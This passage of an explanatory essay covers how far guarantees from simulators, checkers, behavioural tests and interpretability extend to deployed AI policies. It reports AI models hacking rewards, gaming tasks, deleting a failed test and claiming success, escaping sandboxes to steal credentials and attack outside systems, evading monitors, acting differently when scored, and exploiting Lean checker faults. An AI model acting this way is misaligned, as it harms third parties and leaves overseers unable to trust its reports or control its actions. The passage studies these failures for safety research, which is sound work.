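The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go used a rougher version of the same idea, with opponents in place of levels, and KataGo remained vulnerable to new attacks. One obstacle was that finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two methods that may help. MAESTRO builds a joint curriculum of environments and opponents, and MADRID searches for situations that expose a policy's weaknesses without training an opponent.

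Even with a more efficient search, it would still be unclear when to stop. In the small mazes, anyone can compute the best possible return in a level, run the trained policy there and subtract its return from the best. The difference shows whether the theorem's condition holds, but this tests the policy and has to be repeated for each new one. In Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible states, nobody can compute the best result from most positions. A trained adversary, like an attacker in an audit of reward code, gives only a lower bound on how badly KataGo can lose.

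## What a guarantee loses outside the simulator

Suppose the parcel robot's simulator and reward code have passed every check, and training has found the best possible policy for the simulated warehouse. The real floor is still slightly more slippery than the simulated one, and some parcels are heavier. The transfer premise is that what holds in the simulator also holds in deployment. How much return the policy loses in the real warehouse depends on how much the two warehouses differ, and a theorem called the simulation lemma bounds this loss.

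### The simulation lemma

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published the lemma in 2002. It compares the expected return of one policy in two environments that have the same states and actions. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replaced the original limit with the smallest one that always holds. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then for every policy $\pi$ and every starting state $s$

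$$\left|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the policy's expected return from state $s$ in the real warehouse, and $\hat V^\pi(s)$ is the same quantity in the simulator. The term $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible return, which a policy would get by earning a reward of 1 at every step forever, and $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference between the real and simulated rewards in any state.

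The number $\epsilon_T$ limits the errors in the transition function. In every state, the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each possible next state must add up to at most $\epsilon_T$. If the simulated robot moves forward with probability 0.95 and slips with probability 0.05, while the real probabilities are 0.945 and 0.055, the two differences of 0.005 add up to 0.01. The simulator gives moving forward 0.005 of probability that belongs to slipping. This is half the total, which is why the formula contains $\epsilon_T/2$.

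The table shows the limits for an exact reward ($\epsilon_R = 0$) and $\epsilon_T = 0.01$.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Largest possible return | Limit from the 2002 lemma | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

If a simulator misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the real return is guaranteed only to be within about 33 points of the simulated one, out of a possible 100. With $\gamma = 0.999$, which gives weight to events much further ahead, the two may differ by as much as 833 points out of 1,000. The older limit is useless there because it exceeds 1,000, the most that any two returns can differ.

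The proof follows the real robot and the simulated robot from the same starting state and asks how much their probability distributions over states overlap. To measure the overlap, take the smaller of the two probabilities for each state and add these up. The overlap is 1 at the start. At each step, at least a share $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of it remains, so after $t$ steps it is at least

$$(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t.$$

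With $\epsilon_T = 0.01$, the overlap is 61% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 1,000. Within the overlap, the two rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$. Outside it, the proof assumes the worst case, a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The expected rewards at step $t$ therefore differ by at most $1-(1-\epsilon_R)(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$. Multiplying by $\gamma^t$ and summing over all steps gives the formula. The older proof in effect adds an error of 0.005 at every step, so the misplaced probability reaches 100% after 200 steps and keeps growing.

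Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to prove that no smaller limit is possible. In a warehouse version, the simulated robot would earn a point at every step forever, while the real one would break down with probability 0.005 at each step and never move again. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the simulated return is 100 and the real return is 66.9. The slippery floor also has $\epsilon_T = 0.01$, but it slows the robot by only about half a percent. Small errors do the most damage when their effects are irreversible, but the lemma gives both cases the same limit because $\epsilon_T$ measures only how much probability is in the wrong place, not what happens afterwards.

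The limit doubles for a policy that trained in the simulator, even if training found the best policy for the simulator. The best policy for the real warehouse may score 33 points lower in simulation than in reality, so training may select another policy. That policy may score 33 points lower in reality than in simulation, which could leave the company's robot 66 points out of 100 short of the best real policy. At $\gamma = 0.999$, twice the limit is more than the largest possible return, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

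### What engineers would have to measure

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit for a single policy would fall to 1 point out of 100 only if the simulator misplaced no more than about one ten-thousandth of the probability at each step. It would have to be that accurate in every state and for every action, because training may produce any policy and that policy may reach any state. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) states its own version of the condition for all states, actions and time steps.

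Tests on a sample of states estimate the simulator's average error, but the lemma uses its largest error. Suppose the simulator is exactly right in 999 states out of 1,000 and completely wrong in the other, a ramp that it treats as flat. Its average transition error is only 0.002, but its largest is 2, the maximum possible. With $\epsilon_T = 2$, the lemma allows a difference of 99 points out of 100.

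Engineers would need about 7,600 trials with the real robot in just one state (one square, one heading and one speed) to tell a slip rate of 5% from one of 5.5%, if the difference is to equal two standard errors. In practice they would pool measurements from many squares, which assumes that the floor is the same everywhere.

The lemma also requires both environments to have the same states. If the simulator has no forklifts, the engineers have no prediction about forklifts to compare with reality.

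The guarantee covers only the return, so it covers only what the reward measures. If the reward counts parcels, a robot that bruises a worker's ankle on the way to the packing station gets the same return as one that goes around the worker. If a car were trained on a reward from CARLA's collision sensor, its guarantee would omit any collisions the sensor missed. A company can get a guarantee about collisions by defining a second reward, such as 1 for every step without a collision, and applying the lemma to that reward. Someone then has to check that this reward accounts for collisions in the real building.

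### Training in many simulators

The sim-to-real gap is the loss in performance when a policy trained in a simulator is deployed in the real system. The loss can be total. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to push a puck with a robot arm, and it failed in all six of its real trials. They then used the simulator to train policies that explore by moving the puck in many ways, ran those policies on the real arm, and used the resulting data to train a policy for the task. This method succeeded in all six trials. The trials are few, but if the two methods were equally good, the chance of a split this lopsided in favour of the second would be only 1 in 924.

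Exploration is easier to transfer from a simulator than a finished policy because exploring needs less precision than solving the task. For environments with a certain simple structure, Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that transferring exploration can need exponentially fewer real-world trials than transferring the finished policy. But this remedy moves part of the training into the real world, where we can't verify the environment by inspecting its source code.

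Domain randomisation tries to avoid real-world training. Engineers vary the simulator's settings from one episode to the next, so that the robot meets slip rates from 1% to 30%, light and heavy parcels, and fast and slow motors. They hope that the real warehouse will be just one more variation. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, worked out when this hope is justified. They treat the simulator as a set of environments, one for each combination of settings, and define the gap as

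$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}},$$

the best possible return in the real environment minus the trained policy's return there.

Over an episode of $H$ steps, the gap could be as large as $H$, but under their assumptions it grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{H}$. Ignoring constants, which may be large, the gap is 100 points in 10,000 steps (1% of the maximum) and 1,000 points in a million steps (0.1%). When the set is finite and any two of its environments differ clearly somewhere, the gap grows even more slowly, as the cube of the logarithm of $H$.

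The loss per step shrinks because the policy can remember earlier steps. A robot that slips three times in its first ten moves can infer that the floor is slippery and slow down for the rest of the shift. A robot that reacts only to its present position has to use one compromise speed on every floor. A company that relies on this result must therefore give its policy a memory, and training has to find the policy with the best average performance over all the settings.

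Two further assumptions are harder to meet. The first is that one of the simulated environments matches the real one exactly. Wagenmaker and colleagues assume instead that no setting of the simulator reproduces reality, and they expect randomisation to fail in that case. For example, varying the slip rate does not help if the real floor slopes and the simulated one is always level.

The robot must also be able to get from any state to any other within a limited number of steps on average. Chen and colleagues prove that without this condition the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, so the policy may lose a constant share of the return however long it runs. The condition fails if the robot can drive off the edge of a loading dock and cannot get back, which could happen while it is still finding out which warehouse it is in. The guarantee therefore does not cover irreversible accidents, which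 also produce the worst case in the simulation lemma.

### Simulators fitted to the policy

Engineers who fit a simulator to data usually minimise its average prediction error. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose to minimise the largest error that any policy could exploit. If $M$ is the real environment and $\hat M$ the simulator, they look for

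$$\min_{\hat M}\ \max_{\pi}\ \left|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\right|.$$

This describes a game in which one player searches for the policy whose simulated return is furthest from its real return, and the other corrects the simulator to reduce that difference. Dann and colleagues prove that the first player can search using ordinary reinforcement learning, with the simulator's estimated error at each step as the reward. Their result gives a theoretical basis for the earlier suggestion of training a second policy to find simulator faults.

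They also prove that the average difference in return becomes small if some available simulator fits the real data well and the second player's corrections come close enough to the best fixed simulator in hindsight. The bound on this difference contains a factor of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^{3/2}$, which is 990 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the remaining prediction error has to be tiny before the guarantee is useful. In their experiments on simulated control problems, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered for the task. Policies trained only in the resulting simulators did nearly as well as optimal policies.

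The method needs data on what the adversarial policies do in the real environment. In a warehouse, someone would have to let a robot try the manoeuvres that the simulator is most likely to get wrong. The method also makes the simulator accurate only for the given reward. Dann and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the simulator need not reproduce static on a background television. By the same logic, a simulator fitted to a reward for delivering parcels need not predict where people walk unless they delay a parcel.

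### Habits that spread beyond training

For a language model that repairs software, the transition error can be close to zero, because the training container runs the same programs as a customer's computer. The work still differs from training, because a customer may supply no tests, assign an impossible task or give the model access to live systems. In these situations, the model still has whatever habits it learned from faults in its training environments.

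In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that such habits can spread to unrelated behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute later repeated the experiment with public models, and *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes the original design. MacDiarmid's team told a language model about three ways to trick a Python test suite, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests run. They did this either in the prompt or by training the model further on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production runs, where the tricks worked.

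The model learned to use the tricks. In tests unrelated to passing a test suite, it also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share its developers' aims. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov summarize three countermeasures that worked: preventing the reward hacking itself, training the model on a wider range of safety examples with human feedback, and inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the training prompt permits the trick, so the model does not learn to associate using it with disobedience.

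Other teams have reproduced the spread only in part. Golechha and colleagues trained four public models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the models' only information about the tricks came from about 70,000 synthetic documents, two of the four learned to use them. The worst run misbehaved in an average of 12.8% of cases across six tests. Nearly all of this came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate was 65%, compared with 5.5% or less on each of the others. A version of that model trained with the tricks disabled also drifted towards misbehaviour, so reward hacking may not explain all of the misbehaviour.

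Yudelson and Ivanov let two models discover exploits in a varied set of coding environments without hints. One of them, GPT-OSS 120b, learned to replace the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success. Both models also hacked more often in new environments, but they scored about zero on the six tests of wider misbehaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition, but concede that the training may have been too short or too narrow to produce such a disposition.

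The most realistic experiment gave a more worrying result. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that the company knew to be hackable. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its isolated computer, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. However, the trained model looked well behaved in tests with no visible grader, and ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign that anything was wrong.

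These studies support checking training environments, since a loophole in a coding task can cause harmful behavior in tasks far from coding. The harm is hard to predict, though, because similar loopholes led to results ranging from almost no spread of that behavior to simulated attacks on other companies. The studies also differed in the model, the realism of the environments and how the model learned of the loopholes, and none isolates which of these differences mattered.

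Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls faulty training environments "disproportionately large contributors" to misaligned behaviour. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those environments for reward hacks, broken tasks or wrong settings. Some flawed environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

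A model can also pick up habits from environments that the company training it has never seen. Developers often train a model on a stronger model's outputs, and *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that exploits can pass from teacher to student this way. The exploits transferred to new tasks in limited ways, and in several cases lasted longer in models that learned them by reinforcement learning than in models that copied them. A thorough check would therefore have to cover the environments the teacher trained in.

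### Gaming and overreach in use

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested whether finished models exploit badly specified tasks. They built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one, a model has to record the day's confirmed sales and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid one. In another, a customer-service model is supposed to send every customer a link to rate its work, and the test measures whether it withholds the link from rude ones. Every leading model they tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings.

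To test whether reinforcement learning was responsible, they compared four pairs of public models. Each pair consisted of a model and the same model after reinforcement learning had trained it to reason, though one pair also used another training method. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average it rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which is consistent with much of this training using coding and mathematics problems.

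Part of the rise may reflect skill, because some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the companies' training environments, so they can't say whether the models had learned from loopholes or whether training to reason has this effect even without loopholes. If it does, a company could remove every fault from its reward code and still get some of the increase.

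Telling a model exactly which exploit to avoid brought gaming close to zero in the sales setting, and lowered it overall for every model except one that had started with a low rate. But a company can only give such an instruction if it already knows the exploit. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less, as Cawley reported.

Models misbehave less often in records of real work than in tests built to tempt them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents. An agent seriously overstated its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and reported that it had converted the tests.

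Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes similar overreach on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and notified the agencies and the White House. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

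Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than four earlier incidents, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had left the connection open. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had played down strong evidence that the internet was real. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. The researchers later re-ran the model from points partway through its record, with stronger evidence that the systems were real. It mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

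In these incidents the problem was that behaviour transferred from the simulator to the real world, whereas the usual worry is that it won't. A security exercise rewards the model for breaking into whatever it can reach, which is harmless as long as everything within reach is part of the exercise. The model kept doing this in the real world while reasoning that it was still in a simulation. Checking the exercise's tasks and scoring would not have prevented this, but checking its network settings would have.

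Such severe cases are rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

### Policies that tell training from use

A policy that can tell whether it is in training could behave well there and differently elsewhere. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives the best-known form of this argument and calls the behavior "deceptive alignment". Suppose training produces a policy that pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended. If the policy understands that training will change it whenever it scores badly, it has a reason to do what the developers want until training ends.

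That argument makes three demanding assumptions. The policy must have goals that extend beyond the current episode, represent that it is in training and how training changes it, and predict that the pressure will eventually end. A parcel robot with a small network meets none of these conditions. Qi and colleagues found no sign of goals beyond the episode in their reward-hacking model, which pursued only a high score within each task.

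A simpler argument requires no hidden goal. Policies that differ only in states they never reach in training have the same return, as the trillion tied versions of the parcel robot showed. Suppose one policy always obeys a safety rule, and another obeys it only when there are signs that somebody is scoring the session. Training sessions are always scored, so the two policies act identically there and get the same reward. *Norms at a Price* (2026) proves a version of this for any training objective that depends only on behaviour in scored sessions. The proof assumes that the two policies would sometimes act differently in use, and that the second can recognise those occasions.

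In the coin experiment, moving the coin in a few training levels taught the agent what the reward was for. *Norms at a Price* argues that this fix is unavailable here, because only unscored sessions would distinguish the two policies, and adding a session to the training data means scoring it. If developers train on records of real use, the policy can learn to treat whatever sets those sessions apart as another sign of scoring.

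This argument is less convincing when the policy cannot tell scored sessions from unscored ones. A company could choose which real sessions to score by a random draw after each session has ended. The policy then cannot know while acting whether the session will be scored, so it cannot obey only in scored sessions. The proof also shows only that training does not distinguish a policy that always obeys from one that obeys only when scored. Which one training produces depends on the network and the algorithm, and always obeying may well be the simpler rule to learn.

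Scoring real sessions still requires a monitor that notices violations. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses training in which a model earns a reward for completing its task and pays a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Suppose success is worth 1 point, and the model succeeds 90% of the time if it breaks the rule and 50% if it obeys. If the monitor catches a violation with probability $d$ and the penalty is $c$, breaking the rule pays whenever

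$$0.9 - d\,c > 0.5.$$

With a penalty of 1 point and a monitor that catches half of all violations, obeying the rule yields 0.5 and breaking it yields 0.4. If further training teaches the model to evade the monitor and the detection rate $d$ falls to 0.3, breaking the rule yields 0.6 and becomes the better choice. More training has then made the model less safe, which is Baum's main complaint about the method. The same incentive can favour reasoning that explains away evidence that a rule applies, even if nobody scores the reasoning. Anthropic found something similar in Mythos 5, although it looked for the cause in the model's training and could not identify one.

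A perfect monitor would not always be enough. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) points out that a model which weighs the penalty against the reward will break the rule when the task is valuable enough. If success is worth 3 points instead of 1, breaking the rule yields $2.7 - 1 = 1.7$ even when the monitor catches every violation, while obeying yields only 1.5. A larger penalty would fix this example, but to prevent every such case, developers would have to set the penalty above anything the model could ever gain. The paper recommends making the forbidden action impossible when developers can state the rule in advance and no gain should override it. For example, a warehouse could lock its fire doors to the robot instead of penalizing it for going through them.

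Such an analysis describes what reward favours, which a real model may not learn. But the assumption that models can recognise when they are being scored looks increasingly safe. OpenAI notes that several leading models, at intermediate stages of training, reasoned openly about what their grader would reward without any special prompt. According to figures cheema quotes, test awareness shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5.

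Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better in it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. In these long tasks, an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models made the right choice less often in the evaluations than in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation changed little. Telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted its behaviour in opposite directions.

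Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the models guess what a test is measuring and do badly when they guess wrong. Deceptive alignment predicts the opposite, since a policy that hides bad behaviour should do better in tests than in use. Fable 5.2 showed this more worrying pattern, cheating far less once its prompt mentioned a benchmark. A developer who knows only a model's test score therefore can't tell whether it overstates or understates how safely the model will act in use.

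## Checking outputs, testing behaviour and reading a policy's internals

Checking an environment does not show what the policy learned there. Checks of the policy's outputs, behaviour or internals rest on other assumptions and fail in other ways.

| What people check | What they have to assume | What a pass covers | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | training finds a good policy, and the simulator resembles the real system | the training signal, for every policy trained there | the policy does badly in situations it rarely met |
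| Each output | the checker is sound and its specification is right | that one output | the specification is wrong, or the harm comes before the check |
| Behaviour | later situations resemble the tested ones | one policy, in situations like those tested | a rare situation turns up, or the policy recognises tests |
| Internals | the explanation is accurate and complete | untried situations too, in principle | the explanation is plausible but wrong |

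### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it as correct. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.)

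They had to establish four things. The formal statement had to be the Riemann hypothesis and not something similar. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before the proof existed. The code also had to compile, which dozens of people confirmed. Two independent programs then compared the theorem the code proves with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match. Finally, several proof checkers went through an exported copy of the proof, a plain file that cannot run code.

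Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 files compiled and that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check is essential because a file could otherwise add the hypothesis itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

None of this required anyone to understand the argument or to know how Anthropic had trained Claude. A day after the certification, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein was still drafting a 265-page guide to the argument. The draft reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and does not fully prove any of them (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Other people do not have to rely on the agent's results, because the proof and Rubinstein's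 scripts are public and anyone can repeat the checks.

### Checking each proof or only the training

Suppose a company rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, and later asks people to trust the model's mathematics because of that training. Even if Lean never makes a mistake, the training is a much weaker reason to trust a new proof than checking that proof with Lean. A high training reward shows that the model often succeeded on the training problems, but its next proof may still be wrong.

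Unchecked work by strong models can contain mistakes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three were retracted because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the mathematics blog Xena.

Checking each output works even if the model is usually wrong. Let $p$ be the share of its attempts that are correct and $f$ the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one. If the checker accepts every correct attempt, the chance that an accepted proof is correct is

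$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has $p = 0.001$. If the checker accepts one in a million wrong proofs ($f = 10^{-6}$), 99.9% of the accepted proofs are correct. But $f$ depends on the model as well as the checker. If training has taught the model to exploit a fault in the checker, so that 1% of its wrong proofs are accepted, only about 9% of the accepted proofs are correct.

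Models trained to write proofs have learned to exploit faults in proof software. Lean checks every step of a proof with a small central program, the kernel, but much more software surrounds the kernel to help people write proofs. In versions before 4.20.0, a fault in this surrounding software let a command called `apply?` report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces to this fault at least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, and two were for problems in PutnamBench, a harder set. DeepSeek's researchers reported the exploit themselves, according to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026). They could have caught it by checking that the theorem existed after the proof finished.

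The evidence from *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) is more direct because its developers saw the change during training. Around step 80, the share of training problems that the model passed jumped because it had found loopholes in how the reward code checked proofs. The developers added a program to the reward code that analyses each proof's structure for forbidden elements, then resumed training from step 80. On 1,024 training problems, the model trained with the repaired reward produced a higher share of valid proofs than the one trained with the original reward.

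*Potential tactic bug* (Gittis, 2025), a message to a forum for Lean users, describes a smaller case. A model that Gittis was training reached 99.83% on miniF2F, and every one of its proofs used the same fault. The proof Gittis posted as an example replaces the problem with the goal of showing that 2 is less than 2, a false claim that would imply any other. Lean's editor then reported that nothing remained to prove.

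The three cases show that training a prover against Lean is not a reason to accept its proofs unchecked. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* goes further and concludes that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases reward. Three cases don't establish that, and Zhang's small coding models gained little from the weak tests they trained on.

The two uses of a checker also differ in how easily people can recover from a fault. If someone finds a fault in Lean, mathematicians can run the stored proofs through a repaired version and discard any that fail. But repairing a checker doesn't change a policy that has already learned from it. The LongCat developers, for example, had to go back to an earlier copy of their model.

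### What people must read and what they must trust

A proof checker cannot verify that a theorem means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, but a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 apparently solved one competition problem by deriving a contradiction from an error in the problem's formal statement.

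A person can sometimes read the statement in a minute, but sometimes it depends on a great deal of other code. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and it considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is reasonable evidence against errors that would make the theorem false, and so impossible to prove, but it does not rule out errors that would make the theorem weaker.

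People must also check which theorem the code proves. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's release that have Lean code, about 38 have code that does not include the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think it did.

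The checker itself has to be trusted, and in 2026 people found several faults in Lean's kernel. Patrick Hulin found one of them, repaired in July, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Ramana Kumar found another that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. The usual precaution is to run a second, independently written checker, which is unlikely to have the same fault. This protects well against accidents but less well against an opponent who studies all the checkers. According to Lean's release notes, Kumar also built a proof that exploits both the kernel fault he found and an unrelated fault in the second checker, nanoda.

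A better remedy is a checker that has itself been proved correct. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, had just created one called con-leche when Alpöge's proof appeared, and con-leche accepted the proof (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). The guarantee assumes that set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics, contains no contradiction. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. That is hard to reconcile with what the trained provers did, unless he means bugs in the kernel, which none of them is known to have attacked.

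Checking a proof also doesn't show what else the model's code does. Xena describes using a sandbox to compile 13 million lines of AI-written Lean for Anthropic, because such code could in theory delete every file on the machine. The approach therefore works best when the output is inert and people can wait for the result of the check before using it.

### A driving test for policies

Most policies don't produce anything that can be checked so thoroughly. With a test of behaviour, the hard part is to justify conclusions about situations that nobody tried. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, worked out when a short test can do this. They call a policy $\pi$ value aligned, within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

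$$V^*_R(s) - V^\pi_R(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

where $R$ is the reward that the human intends. The left side is the policy's regret from state $s$, so the regret must be small wherever the policy starts.

Suppose a warehouse company charges its robot 1 point for each dry square it crosses and 4 points for each wet one. At every puddle, the robot can either cross one wet square or go round over 2, 3, 5 or 8 dry ones. The company wants it to go round when the detour is 2 or 3 squares and to cross when it is 5 or 8. The robot has its own costs, $d$ for a dry square and $m$ for a wet one, which the company doesn't know. A tester asks two questions:

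- Would it rather cross three dry squares or one wet one? If it prefers the dry squares, then $m > 3d$.
- Would it rather cross one wet square or five dry ones? If it prefers the wet square, then $m < 5d$.

Together, the two answers imply that $d$ is positive and that $m$ lies between $3d$ and $5d$. This determines the robot's choice at every puddle in the building, so it will also go round when the detour is 2 squares and cross when it is 8.

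The general method works the same way. The reward must be a weighted sum of features, such as wet and dry squares, that the human and the robot both use. Each comparison between a best action and a worse one gives an inequality that the robot's weights should satisfy. Many of these inequalities follow from others, and a standard calculation removes them. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot on an island earns 50 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 for each ordinary square and 50 for stepping into water. Two questions are enough to certify any robot that meets the assumptions.

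The main assumption is that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes the best action for some reward. This lets a tester infer its choices in untried situations from a few answers, but a trained policy may not be rational in this sense. KataGo would choose a won game over a lost one in any such test, yet it still fails to save its loops of stones. The agent that ran past the coin would cause a different problem, because a test built around coins and obstacles would omit the direction of travel, which is the feature the agent actually followed.

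The answers must also reflect what the robot will do. A tester who can only watch which action a policy takes cannot certify the policy exactly, because a policy that acts partly at random may choose correctly now and differently next time. Brown and colleagues offer approximate tests for this case, the best of which was almost perfectly accurate in small grid worlds.

They also tried the method on a simulated driving task in which the human's values had to be inferred from comparisons between routes. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every policy correctly, and one of these needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy fell to 72%. They further prove that a test with two queries can cover an infinite family of environments with the same states and reward. But the tester must be able to build any environment and read off the robot's complete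 policy in it, so each "query" involves learning the robot's action in every state.

### What researchers can read inside a network

If testers could see how a policy reaches its decisions, they would not have to assume that it is rational. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break neural networks down fully into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

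One of Lindsey's reasons is that Anthropic needs to investigate actual misbehaviour by its models, including attacks on real systems, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

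The more promising tools translate a network's internal activity into text. A natural language autoencoder uses two copies of the model under study (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy turns a set of internal numbers into a description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases that tests of behaviour can easily miss, in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

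However, the training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the two copies could in principle pass information through odd wording that misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. Anthropic's monitoring already uses tools that translate activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

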